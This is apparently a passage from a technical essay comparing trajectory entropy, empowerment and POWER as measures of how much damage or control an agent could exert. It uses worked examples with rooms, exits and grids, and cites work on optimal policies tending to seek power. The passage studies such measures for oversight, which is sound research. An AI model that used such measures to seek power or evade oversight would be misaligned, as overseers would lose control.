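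Randomness in the environment does not fix the measure. If the recursion still counts the surprise of the environment's response, the one-exit room with the faulty lamp scores 1 bit, even though the robot cannot affect the lamp. With an even reference over the doors, the hall scores $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.42 bits, all from the lamp. If the reference also includes the environment's probabilities, the noise cancels and every state scores zero again.

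Making the weights add up to 1 separately in each state causes the problem. The robot has four buttons, some of which have the same effect. If buttons with the same effect share a weight of 1, the total weight of the buttons is 1 in the one-exit room, 2 in the two-exit room and 4 in the four-exit room, which restores the hall's 2.81 bits. Dividing each room's weights by their total would remove the information about how many different things the robot can do there.

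A prior can still add up to 1 if the designer spreads it over all complete trajectories. For example, if each of the seven trajectories from the hall has a weight of 1/7, the score of a place is the logarithm of the total weight of the trajectories still open to the robot there. This is 0 bits in the hall and −0.81, −1.81 and −2.81 bits in the rooms with four, two and one exits. Each score is 2.81 bits lower than with plain entropy, so the differences between places are the same.

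### Who sets the prior?

Dima and colleagues use plain entropy, which gives all states of their model equal weight. They mention an "uninformative prior" when estimating how many attempts their planning algorithm needs to find suitable reference policies. There they assume that the policies' values are spread evenly in all directions, which gives an expected $2d+1$ attempts for $d$ evaluation metrics. This assumption doesn't assign weights to states, and neither does anything in the paper's supplement.

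The same holds for the documentation of related software from the SatisfIA project, a group led by Heitzig that designs agents to meet targets instead of maximising a score. The notes to the project's *webppl-agents-satisfia* list several quantities an agent can consider when choosing an action. One is "messing potential", the largest trajectory entropy the agent could produce from the state the action leads to. Divergence from a reference policy is a separate item, so the reference policy does not serve as a baseline for the entropy. The user can adjust how much each item counts and add other safety terms, but the notes list no reference prior over states.

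In practice, whoever draws up the list of states also chooses the prior. A designer can lower an agent's score by merging states or raise it by splitting them, perhaps without noticing that this changes more than the level of detail. If a system learns its own model of the world, the training process sets the prior without anyone choosing it.

Two engineers can know everything about a building and still disagree about whether four exits onto the same pavement are four outcomes or one, because they disagree about which differences matter. Jaynes's requirement that people with the same information assign the same prior is reasonable when the prior describes beliefs, but it does not settle this disagreement. It makes sense to write down the prior's weights and test how much the ranking of states depends on them.

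### Adding a log of actions

A measure of power can depend heavily on how states are described. One example comes from a forum exchange about another measure, POWER, which Turner and co-authors define as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from a state over a distribution of reward functions. A critic suggested adding a log to the state that records every past action and affects nothing else. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different state. If the same number of actions is available everywhere, the possible futures form a tree that branches equally at every point. If the reward for each state is also drawn independently from the same distribution, all states have the same POWER.

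The log evens out trajectory entropy across states in the same way. For the robot with four buttons everywhere, two buttons that open the same door now lead to different states, because the log records which one the robot pressed. The state recursion therefore gives the same scores as the action-state recursion, and those scores don't depend on the building. With $k$ actions everywhere and $n$ steps to go, every state has $k^n$ paths. *The various facets of random walk entropy* (2010) gives the same count for any network in which every node has $k$ links.

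A defender of POWER accepted the calculation but denied that it made the measure meaningless. The defender argued that most reward functions on the enlarged set of states depend on what is in the log, whereas the goals people might give an agent are mostly about the rest of the world. The critic replied that recordings from a security camera in the room would do the same job as the log. The defender answered that the log, unlike a camera, would go on recording the agent's choices even after the agent was destroyed. The critic then argued more generally that if a world is deterministic and its history can be worked out from its present state, that state already records past actions, unless different actions had exactly the same effect.

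Both points also apply to trajectory entropy. Real rooms keep traces of past events, such as scuff marks and warm buttons, so a very detailed description contains something close to a log. But the scores level out completely only if the state records every choice, including choices that affect nothing else. A camera can't record what the robot does once someone locks the robot in a cupboard, so being in the cupboard still scores lower than being in the hall.

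A reference prior can undo the effect of the log. In the hall, the two logged versions of the one-exit room get a weight of 1/2 each because they differ only in which button the robot pressed. In the one-exit room, the four logged versions of the place outside get a weight of 1/4 each. If logged versions elsewhere are weighted in the same way, the total weight of the paths from the hall is 7 again. But to assign these weights, the designer has to decide that the contents of the log don't matter. The defender of POWER made the same judgement when he said that realistic goals mostly ignore the log.

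### How far ahead to look

The hall needs no choice of time horizon because everything ends after two steps. In a world with loops, the robot can keep making choices forever. Savas and colleagues showed that the total entropy may then have no finite maximum, although each step adds at most the logarithm of the number of states. A modeller can count only a fixed number of steps, measure the growth in bits per step, or give later steps less weight.

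Two states are enough to compare these methods. In state $A$ the robot can stay or move to $B$. In $B$ it can only go back to $A$. With $n$ steps to go, the numbers of paths follow the rules

$$N_A(n)=N_A(n-1)+N_B(n-1),\qquad N_B(n)=N_A(n-1),$$

starting from $N_A(0)=N_B(0)=1$. These are the Fibonacci numbers.

| Steps to go | Paths from $A$ | Paths from $B$ | Score of $A$ | Score of $B$ | Best probability of staying in $A$ |
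|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.600 |
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 3.70 bits | 3 bits | 0.615 |
| 10 | 144 | 89 | 7.17 bits | 6.48 bits | 0.618 |

The scores keep rising with the number of steps, so a score of 7 bits means little without that number. After the first few steps, each extra step multiplies the number of paths from either state by about 1.618, the golden ratio, and so adds $\log_2 1.618$, or about 0.69 bits, to the score.

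The number 1.618 comes from the *adjacency matrix*, a table with a 1 wherever the robot can go from one state to another in a single step and a 0 everywhere else:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the list of path counts by $M$ adds one step. In the long run, repeated multiplication stretches the list by the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the matrix, which here is the positive solution of $\lambda^2=\lambda+1$. If the robot can get from every state to every other and the loops don't force it into a fixed rhythm, the score after many steps is approximately

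$$V_n(s)\approx n\log\lambda+\log v(s)+\text{constant},$$

where $v$ is the eigenvector that belongs to $\lambda$. The first term is the same for all states. The eigenvector contains the differences between them, and here it gives $A$ 1.618 times the value of $B$, a lasting advantage of 0.69 bits. This equals the growth rate because a robot that starts in $B$ loses one step getting to $A$.

The growth rate alone therefore cannot rank $A$ and $B$. It differs between two states only if they can reach different loops, as when the robot has gone through a one-way door and cannot return to a richer part of the world. It is also unaffected by delay, so a state a million steps from a richly connected region has the same growth rate as a state inside it. To compare states within a connected world, we can subtract $\log_2\lambda$ bits per step. After ten steps, this leaves 0.23 bits for $A$ and −0.47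 bits for $B$, and these remainders barely change with more steps. The subtraction is equivalent to using a reference prior that gives every state a weight of $1/\lambda$.

### The maximal-entropy random walk

The policy that goes with the growth rate is the *maximal-entropy random walk*, which *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (2008) introduced as a new class of random walk. The probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$ is

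$$P_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}}{\lambda}\,\frac{v_j}{v_i},$$

so the walk favours next states from which more paths continue. All paths with the same length, start and end are equally likely. *Generalized optimal paths and weight distributions revealed through the large deviations* (2020) uses this walk on directed networks, where some links go only one way, as in the example with $A$ and $B$. On these networks, too, the walk produces entropy at the rate $\log\lambda$ per step, the highest possible for such a walk.

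By contrast, an ordinary random walk chooses evenly among the available next states. *Maximal Entropy Random Walk* (2012) explains that this maximises the entropy of each choice, whereas the maximal-entropy walk maximises the entropy of the whole path. In the example, an ordinary walk in $A$ stays there with probability 0.5 and produces 0.67 bits per step in the long run. A maximal-entropy walk stays with probability 0.618 and produces 0.69 bits per step, because it enters $B$ less often and so makes fewer forced moves.

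The softmax policy approaches the maximal-entropy walk as the number of remaining steps grows. In the table, the best probability of staying in $A$ settles at 0.618. Over exactly ten steps from $A$, the maximal-entropy walk produces 7.13 bits, slightly less than the maximum of 7.17, because its probabilities don't depend on how many steps remain.

In uneven worlds, a maximal entropy random walk can behave very differently from an ordinary one. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* studied a regular lattice with a few defects and found that the walk concentrates in the largest nearly spherical defect-free region. Over a long horizon, a danger signal based on this score therefore mostly reflects the largest open region within the agent's reach and depends less on local differences.

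We can calculate the number for a small example in the supplement to the paper by Dima and colleagues. An agent starts in the middle of a five-by-five grid and has ten steps, in each of which it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The largest eigenvalue for this grid is $1+2\sqrt3$, or 4.46, which gives a growth rate of 2.16 bits per step. Counting paths of states gives 22.2 bits for the middle and 20.2 bits for a corner. This difference is already close to its long-run value, which the eigenvector puts at exactly 2 bits. The action-state recursion gives 23.2 bits in both places, because the agent has five actions wherever it stands.

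### A horizon can reverse the ranking

On the grid, the middle scores higher than the corner at every horizon, but other comparisons depend on the horizon. Suppose a lobby has eight exits, each leading to a place where nothing more can happen, and a tunnel leads in three forced steps to state $A$ of the previous example. The lobby scores 3 bits from the first step onwards. The tunnel scores zero for the first three steps, 2.32 bits after six, 3 bits after seven, and more than the lobby from then on. The lobby therefore ranks as more dangerous than the tunnel if we look six steps ahead, but less dangerous if we look eight steps ahead.

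Discounting avoids a sharp cut-off. The designer multiplies the value of the next state by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a step $t$ moves into the future counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the present one. Without randomness, the state recursion becomes

$$V(s)=\log\sum_{s'\text{ reachable from }s}\exp\big(\gamma V(s')\big).$$

The result is finite even in a world with loops. With $\gamma=0.9$, state $A$ scores 7.14 bits and $B$ scores 6.43, close to their scores over ten steps. This is because discounting by 0.9 is equivalent to giving the process a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each step. The process then lasts ten steps on average, and the discounted score is the expected sum of the entropies of those steps.

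The discount also changes the optimal policy. With $\gamma=0$, only the next step counts, and the robot leaves $A$ half the time, like an ordinary random walker. It stays in $A$ with probability 0.57 when $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.61 when $\gamma=0.9$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the policy approaches the maximal-entropy walk. The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discounts in this way, so the behavior of an agent that follows it depends on the designer's choice of $\gamma$.

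Discounting makes the value finite, but the score is no longer the logarithm of a number of paths, because the recursion raises each count to the power $\gamma$ before adding it to the others. The ranking problem also remains. The lobby still scores 3 bits, while the tunnel scores 5.21 bits with $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.20 bits with $\gamma=0.5$. Their ranking reverses at a discount factor of about 0.85.

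The modeller also has to choose the length of a step. A robot that chooses between two doors once a second can produce 60 bits in a minute. If the modeller lets it choose twice a second, it can produce 120. For some machines the hardware determines the step length, but for a person or a company there is no obvious number of choices per day. The effect of a discount factor per step also depends on the step length, since 0.9 per second discounts the future much faster than 0.9 per hour.

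A designer who wants a safety criterion to account for lasting damage has to model the world for some time after the agent stops acting. In the model of Dima and colleagues, terminal states score zero by definition, so if the model ends with the task, nothing that happens afterwards can add to the disordering potential. Suppose a cleaning robot finishes at noon and can leave a tap running. If the model ends at noon, the tap adds at most one bit, for whether it is on or off. If the model runs until evening, the score can also include the different ways the water might spread through the building.

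## How does trajectory entropy differ from empowerment?

Suppose a robot can leave a tap running but can't control how the water spreads through the building. Maximum trajectory entropy counts all the ways the water might spread, because they make the future harder to predict. Empowerment counts only what the robot can control, which here is at most one bit (whether the tap is on or off). Much of the difference between the two measures comes from this kind of environment noise. The rest comes from which part of the future each measure covers, whether the agent can react along the way, and what it can perceive.

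### Writing information into the world

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), asked how much information an agent could "inject" into its own sensor. The agent picks a sequence of $n$ actions in advance, carries it out, and reads the sensor once at the end. Its *n-step empowerment* in state $s$ is the channel capacity from the sequence to that reading:

$$E_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s).$$

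An agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same to it has an empowerment of zero. If it can reliably produce either of two results that it can tell apart, its empowerment is one bit. Salge and colleagues show that in a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. The robot in the hall with three doors has seven two-step plans, which lead to seven different places outside. Its two-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits, the same as its maximum trajectory entropy.

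The probabilities in this formula have to describe cause and effect. Suppose a robot always presses its left button when a faulty lamp is on and its right button when the lamp is off. Its presses are perfectly correlated with the lamp's state, yet the robot has no influence on the lamp. To find the channel, we need to know what would happen if someone set the robot's action from outside, and we may not be able to learn that from a record of its past behaviour.

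Because mutual information is symmetric, there are two ways to read empowerment. For a single step,

$$I(A;S') = H(S')-H(S'\mid A) = H(A)-H(A\mid S').$$

The mutual information that empowerment maximizes is the variety of possible outcomes minus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. It also equals the variety of actions the agent could take minus the uncertainty about its action that remains once the outcome is known. Kiefer describes the trade-off in both ways, as varied outcomes that stay controllable and as varied actions that stay reliably related to what the agent observes.

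In the two-exit room, two of the robot's four buttons open each exit. If the robot presses all four equally often, the outcome has one bit of variety and no noise, so empowerment is $1-0=1$ bit. Counting from the actions instead, there are two bits of variety and one bit of ambiguity, so the result is again $2-1=1$ bit. In the one-exit room with the faulty lamp, the two calculations are $1-1$ and $2-2$, so the robot has no empowerment. Empowerment leaves out both the lamp and the four useless buttons, whereas the state recursion gives that room 1 bit for the lamp, and the action-state recursion gives it 3 bits for the lamp and the buttons.

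### Finding the capacity by repeated correction

When actions have random effects, there is usually no simple formula for the capacity. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts with any probabilities $p_a$ that give every action some chance and improves them step by step. It scores each action by how distinctive its results are, meaning how far they diverge from the results of the whole mixture $q(s')$. Then it shifts probability towards the distinctive actions:

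$$d_a=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s')},\qquad p_a\;\leftarrow\;\frac{p_a\,2^{d_a}}{\sum_b p_b\,2^{d_b}}.$$

The average of the scores $d_a$ is the current estimate of the capacity, and the algorithm stops when this estimate hardly changes.

The commuter is a good test because we already know that her arrivals carry the most information if she takes the bus on 40 per cent of days. If she chooses the bicycle and the bus equally often, the bicycle scores 0.42 bits and the bus 0.21. The first correction lowers the bus's share to 46 per cent, and the second lowers it to 44. At 40 per cent, both options have the same score, so a further correction leaves the share unchanged.

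Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, describe the same algorithm as two alternating steps. One finds the best way to guess the action from its result, and the other adjusts the action probabilities to make that guess more informative. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The number of plans is a bigger obstacle, because each sequence of actions counts as a separate input. With five possible actions and plans ten actions long, there are nearly ten million inputs.

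### A door with chance behind it

The hall now has a fourth door, which leads to a room where the robot can't do anything and chance picks one of 16 equally likely outcomes. The other three rooms still have one, two and four exits.

For maximum trajectory entropy, the new room is worth 4 bits, as much as a room with 16 exits. The hall rises from 2.81 bits to

$$\log_2(1+2+4+16)=\log_2 23\approx 4.52\text{ bits}.$$

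For empowerment, the new door adds one option, because the robot can choose to go through it but can't choose which of the 16 outcomes follows. Any of those outcomes would show that it went through the door, so the robot now has eight distinguishable plans instead of seven, and its empowerment is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. Its empowerment would still be 3 bits if the door led to a million possible outcomes.

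The policies differ even more than the scores. The robot takes the chance door 16 times in 23 when maximising entropy and one time in eight when maximising information.

| Policy | Trajectory entropy | Environment noise | Information from the robot's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises entropy | 4.52 bits | 2.78 bits | 1.74 bits |
| Maximises information | 3.50 bits | 0.50 bits | 3.00 bits |

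In each row, the information is the entropy minus the noise. This subtraction works in any finite world. For a policy $\pi$ that starts from $s$, let

$$J^\pi(s)=H^\pi(S_1,\dots,S_T\mid s)-N^\pi(s),\qquad N^\pi(s)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(S_t\mid S_{t-1},A_{t-1}).$$

Here $A_{t-1}$ is the action that leads from $S_{t-1}$ to $S_t$, and $N^\pi$ is the total environment noise. The largest possible $J^\pi$ is the empowerment over whole trajectories, or *trajectory empowerment*. Since noise is never negative, $J^\pi$ cannot exceed the trajectory entropy of the same policy, so trajectory empowerment cannot exceed maximum trajectory entropy.

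We can also put bounds on the gap. It is at least the noise under the policy that maximises information, because that policy's entropy is its information plus its noise. It is at most the noise under the policy that maximises entropy, because that policy's information is the maximum entropy minus its noise. In the hall, the gap is 1.52 bits, and the bounds are 0.50 and 2.78. The two measures are therefore equal if and only if some policy reaches the maximum entropy with no noise. This is always true in a world without randomness, as long as we compare whole trajectories.

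### End states, fixed plans and sensors

As originally defined, empowerment doesn't compare whole trajectories, because the agent reads its sensor only once, after its last action. Suppose all seven exits from the original three rooms open onto the same pavement, which the model treats as one state. The robot's two-step empowerment is then zero, because it ends up in the same place whatever it does, even though its trajectories pass through different rooms. If the model also records which exit the robot used, for example as an intermediate doorway state, there are still seven trajectories and the trajectory entropy is still 2.81 bits.

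This difference can become very large even without noise. Klyubin and colleagues consider an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions or stay where it is. After $n$ steps it can be in any of $2n^2+2n+1$ cells, and its empowerment is the logarithm of that number. It has $5^n$ possible trajectories. After five steps its empowerment is 5.93 bits and its maximum trajectory entropy is 11.61 bits. After a hundred steps, the figures are 14.3 and 232 bits. Most of the 232 bits describe the route rather than the final cell. That detail is unnecessary if you only care where a delivery robot leaves its parcel, but it matters if the robot could knock people over on the way.

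The original definition of empowerment also requires the agent to commit to its whole plan before it starts. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two landings at random. Each landing has two buttons, one for the garden and one for the street, but their positions are swapped between landings. Whichever button the robot decides on in advance, it ends up in the garden half the time and in the street half the time, so its choice gives no information about where it ends up. If it can look at the landing first, it can choose its destination with certainty, and it has one bit of empowerment. Maximum trajectory entropy always allows the policy to react, and it is two bits here, one for the landing and one for the destination.

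Researchers call these *open-loop* and *closed-loop* empowerment. Salge and colleagues reported in 2013 that most calculations had used the open-loop version. They expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, though they cited an example by Capdepuy in which it increased empowerment. The lift example shows that the effect of feedback can depend heavily on the scenario.

A robot that can't tell the landings apart gains nothing from being allowed to react. In the general ordering given by Salge and colleagues, empowerment is lowest when the agent knows nothing about the state of the world, at least as high on average when it can recognise some coarse context, and highest when it knows the exact state.

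Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses after it acts. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their grid that the agent could push. When the agent's sensor showed the box's position, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it. Empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere if the sensor showed only the agent's own position, even though the agent could push the box just as well.

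This is reasonable for a drive that an animal might follow, since an animal can't make use of effects it never notices. For an overseer it is a serious gap, because a robot can do damage that it doesn't perceive. Many later papers close the gap by replacing the agent's sensor with the state of the world. Perception can also enter a measure of path entropy. When Mylonas extended MOP to agents with incomplete information, the agent's beliefs became part of the state, so the entropy of its changing beliefs can count as well, although that term had a weight of zero in the simulations.

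### A Bellman equation for control

Trajectory entropy has a *Bellman equation*, which writes the value of a state as something the agent gets now plus the expected value of the next state. Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz write in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle (MOP) Compared* that empowerment has no Bellman equation because mutual information is not additive, although approximations exist.

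They are right about the original definition. Suppose every exit leads to the same pavement and the doorways are not states of their own. The robot's first action selects one of three rooms, which gives 1.58 bits of information. Its second action takes it to the pavement, where its position no longer depends on which room it chose. Adding up the information at each step would give 1.58 bits, but the two-step empowerment is zero. Because later steps can erase information from earlier ones, a measure based only on the final state can't be a sum over steps.

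A whole trajectory erases nothing. By the chain rule, its entropy is a sum over steps, and so is the noise. Subtracting one from the other at each step leaves $H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid s,A)$, which is the mutual information between the action and the next state. Trajectory empowerment, written $C(s)$, therefore follows the recursion

$$C(s)=\max_{p}\Big[I(A;S'\mid s)+\sum_{s'}q(s')\,C(s')\Big],$$

with $C(s)=0$ in terminal states. The only change from the state recursion is that this one leaves out the noise of each step.

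In the hall, the rooms with one, two and four exits still score 0, 1 and 2 bits. The chance room scores 0 because the robot has no influence there. The hall therefore scores $\log_2(1+2+4+1)=3$ bits, as if the fourth door led to another room with one exit. The best policy chooses the doors in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 1. A robot that considered only the current step would choose evenly among the four doors, getting 2 bits from that choice and an average of 0.75 bits from the rooms, for a total of 2.75.

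In the commuter example, noise makes actions hard to tell apart. When her later choice between the café and her desk is included, the recursion gives $\log_2(9/4)$, or 1.17 bits, for being at home, compared with a maximum trajectory entropy of 1.58 bits. She reaches 1.17 bits by taking the bus on two days out of nine, whereas taking it on two days out of three maximises entropy.

Tiomkin and Tishby (2017) published this recursion for agents that react to what happens, in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*. They used *directed information*, which measures how much information each action gives about the states that follow it, but not how much earlier states influence the actions. Mutual information between the full sequences includes both. For example, suppose the robot on the random landing always presses left on one landing and right on the other. Its button then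 reveals which landing it was on, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but the directed information is zero because the robot has not chosen anything.

Tiomkin and Tishby solved their equation with an extended Blahut-Arimoto algorithm that also values each action for the information later actions can carry. They tested it by choosing where to put a firehouse in a grid city. The blocks with the most directed information were roughly those with the shortest average distance to all others, and in a city without walls, the same block was best by both measures. But their equation for an unlimited horizon has no discount, so the sum grows without limit if the agent can keep exerting control forever.

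Leibfried and colleagues added a discount factor and proved that the resulting equation has exactly one solution. Their version also includes an ordinary reward, and setting its weight to zero leaves only empowerment. The proof is difficult because the information gained from an action depends on how likely the agent was to take the other actions, unlike the fixed reward in a standard Bellman equation. Their algorithm therefore runs Blahut-Arimoto inside every update of the values. In a small grid world, it gave high values to open areas and low values to corners and dead ends, as multi-step empowerment would.

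Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, turns the same quantity into a reward for each step: the logarithm of the factor by which the action raised the probability of the next state. The average of this reward is the mutual information, and a learning agent can add it up over time. So whether a measure has a Bellman equation depends on whether it covers the whole path or only where the path ends, not on whether it is path entropy or empowerment.

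### Entropy under a constraint

Kiefer argues that empowerment, MOP and active inference are all versions of constrained entropy maximisation. (Active inference is a theory in which agents act to keep their observations close to what their model of the world leads them to expect.) Empowerment makes the constraint explicit, since variety counts only as far as the agent controls it. MOP seems to have no constraint at all, because it adds up the entropy of the actions and of the environment's responses:

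$$\alpha H(A\mid s)+\beta H(S'\mid s,A).$$

But the weight $\beta$ need not be positive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a different choice of weights makes the agent prefer predictable transitions. Kiefer points out that MOP with a negative $\beta$ approximates empowerment, because the agent seeks varied actions with predictable results. He adds that this departs from the spirit of MOP.

The approximation's accuracy depends on the kind of noise. The table shows the best total with $\alpha=1$ and no discount, first for the hall with the chance door and one action for each door and exit, then for the commuter's arrival alone.

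| Quantity maximised | Hall with chance door | Commuter's arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy plus noise ($\beta=1$) | 4.52 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Action entropy alone ($\beta=0$) | 3.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Action entropy minus noise ($\beta=-1$) | 2.82 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Empowerment | 3.00 bits | 0.32 bits |

The negative weight helps with the commuter, whose bus is sometimes early and so looks like a bicycle, but it overcorrects in the hall. There, the outcome always shows which door the robot took, so the 16 random outcomes don't reduce its empowerment. Yet with $\beta=-1$ the robot takes the chance door only one time in 113.

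Empowerment is the entropy of the actions minus ambiguity, or equivalently the entropy of the outcomes minus noise. Subtracting noise from the entropy of the actions mixes the two forms. If four buttons all open the same exit, the mixed formula gives 2 bits instead of zero. Kiefer uses the mixed formula when he rewrites empowerment in the notation of active inference, although he states both correct forms earlier in the paper. His broader comparison doesn't depend on this formula, but a designer who wants empowerment can't rely on setting $\beta$ to $-1$ to get it.

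Kiefer also argues that MOP has a hidden constraint. Its agents avoid death because the models treat death as an absorbing state, where nothing varies any more. In reality, a dead body decays and scatters, which increases the entropy of the whole system. Kiefer concludes that death should attract an agent that maximises entropy, unless the model separates the agent from its environment and ties the agent's variety to its ability to act.

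Suppose the fourth door in the hall leads to a shredder, and the 16 outcomes are the ways the robot's scraps can land. Maximum trajectory entropy still gives the room behind the door 4 bits and sends the robot there 16 times in 23. Empowerment gives the room zero bits, because a shredded robot has no choices left. The entropy of the robot's actions is also zero there, which is why MOP agents with $\beta=0$ don't have this problem.

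### Unleashing and steering

Which measure to use depends on whether we are worried about the unpredictability an agent could cause or the control it could exercise. The chance room has 4 bits of entropy and 0 bits of empowerment, while a room with eight exits has 3 bits of each, so the chance room ranks higher by entropy but lower by empowerment.

Trajectory entropy is a better choice than empowerment for the internal failures that Dima and colleagues have in mind. A malfunctioning robot that starts a fire has no control over how the fire spreads, but the people in the building still have to deal with it. Empowerment would count the fire as a single option, no more important than switching on a light.

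The drawback of trajectory entropy is that it also counts noise unrelated to the agent. A robot locked in a cupboard scores high if the model includes the weather outside. One remedy is to subtract the smallest trajectory entropy that any policy could achieve from the same state. This removes the weather, which is equally unpredictable whatever the robot does. The hall keeps its full 4.52 bits, because the robot could have made its trajectory fully predictable by taking the one-exit door. The corrected score is also never lower than trajectory empowerment, because the noise under any policy is at least as large as the entropy subtracted. But the correction is still imperfect. If a lamp flickers at random and the robot can only switch it off, the robot scores 1 bit, even though it can't make anything less predictable.

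Empowerment is a better measure than trajectory entropy of whether an AI system could bring about whatever outcome it wants, and of how much say people have over their own lives. Trajectory entropy can be high even when an agent has little control over what happens. For example, a gambler's evening at a roulette table is very unpredictable, but the gambler has little power over how it turns out.

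Even then, trajectory entropy may be worth tracking, because noise in a model often reflects what the modeller doesn't know. Suppose the outcome behind the fourth door depends on how hard the robot pushes, but the modeller left the force of the push out of the list of actions. A robot that learns to control its push can choose among all 23 trajectories, so its empowerment rises from 3 bits to 4.52. Its maximum trajectory entropy was 4.52 bits from the start. Trajectory entropy therefore gives an earlier warning to an overseer who may be underestimating an agent's skill, provided the model includes the outcomes.

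## Does more trajectory entropy mean more options or more power?

Whether the robot has more options in the hall than in the one-exit room depends on whether "option" means a button it can press, a route it can take or a place where it can end up. The robot has four buttons everywhere, but in the one-exit room it has only one route and one destination. If the one-exit room and one exit of the two-exit room open onto the same garden, the hall has seven routes, which give 2.81 bits, but only six destinations, which give 2.58 bits.

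Mobility in Othello is the number of moves a player can make. Counting moves works well in Othello because different moves lead to different positions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) treats empowerment as mobility for a world where outcomes are partly random, roughly the logarithm of the effective number of states an agent can bring about. Similarly, a goalkeeper facing a penalty stands in the middle of the goal because he can reach either side from there.

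They also calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi has six actions, so it has 216 three-step plans wherever it is, but the effective number of resulting states ranges from about 5 to about 16, and is low in the corners and high in the centre. It also rises near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is on board, near the destination, although the calculation includes no reward for carrying anyone. Part of the rise occurs because the simulation puts the taxi back in the centre after each delivery.

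### Freedom as a number of options

Economists have had a similar argument about how to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms. Applied to rooms with exits, they are:

1. Any two rooms with a single exit offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. Two exits offer more freedom than either of them alone.
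3. Adding the same new exit to two rooms does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The only way to rank freedom that satisfies these axioms is by the number of options. The first axiom implies that a room that opens only onto the garden offers as much freedom as one that opens only onto the street. If we add an exit to the yard to both, the third axiom keeps them equal, and repeating such swaps makes all two-exit rooms equal, then all three-exit rooms, and so on. The second axiom implies that a room with exits to the garden and the street offers more freedom than one with only the garden exit. If we add a yard exit to both of these rooms, the third axiom implies that three exits offer more freedom than two.

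Pattanaik and Xu saw this as a kind of impossibility result, because reasonable-looking axioms lead to a rule that ignores what the options are. By that rule, a choice among three flooded cellars offers more freedom than a choice between a garden and a street. The economist Amartya Sen argued that judging someone's freedom requires taking their preferences into account. The same objection applies to maximum trajectory entropy, which in a room with exits is the logarithm of the number of exits.

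Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, measured freedom by the entropy of the choices people actually make. Applied to the popular vote, this measure ranks 1860 and 1912 as the freest American presidential elections, at 1.87 bits each, and 1964 as the least free, at 0.98 bits. One objection is that a 90-to-10 landslide between two candidates scores only 0.47 bits, even if everyone could campaign and vote freely. Suppes conceded that this has some force, though he expected that a free process would usually show in the results. Maximum entropy avoids the problem, since two candidates give 1 bit however people vote.

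Suppes also considered an election in which all the voters vote for themselves, which gives the highest entropy a single election can have. But if they do this every time, each vote is predictable from the last one, so the entropy per election is zero given the past elections. He also didn't think that more freedom in his sense is always better, because a country whose votes are spread evenly over very many candidates may be hard to govern. For candidates who are alike in every relevant way, he counted types of candidate instead of individuals and allowed the types to have different weights, much like the weights on near-duplicate outcomes in a reference prior.

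*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) defines the diversity of a set as the total value of all attributes that at least one member has. Suppose that getting to the street and getting to the garden are each worth 1, and the exact position of each exit is worth 0.1. Four exits onto the street then score 1.4, while one exit onto the street and one onto the garden score 2.2. A flooded cellar adds nothing if none of its attributes has any value. The drawback is that somebody has to list the attributes and assign their values.

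### POWER in the hall

POWER averages over the goals that an agent might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random, and $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted total reward that an optimal agent would collect starting from $s$. The formula subtracts the reward of the current state because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

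Suppose the robot stays for good at whichever place outside it reaches. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, only the reward there matters. Let these rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the robot know them before it moves. It then goes to the best place it can reach. The chance that $n$ rewards are all below $x$ is $x^n$, so the best one averages

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

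The rooms therefore have a POWER of 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and the hall has 7/8.

| Place | Maximum trajectory entropy | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Room with one exit | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| Room with two exits | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Room with four exits | 2 bits | 0.800 |
| Hall | 2.81 bits | 0.875 |
| Chance room with 16 outcomes | 4 bits | 0.500 |
| Hall with chance door added | 4.52 bits | 0.876 |

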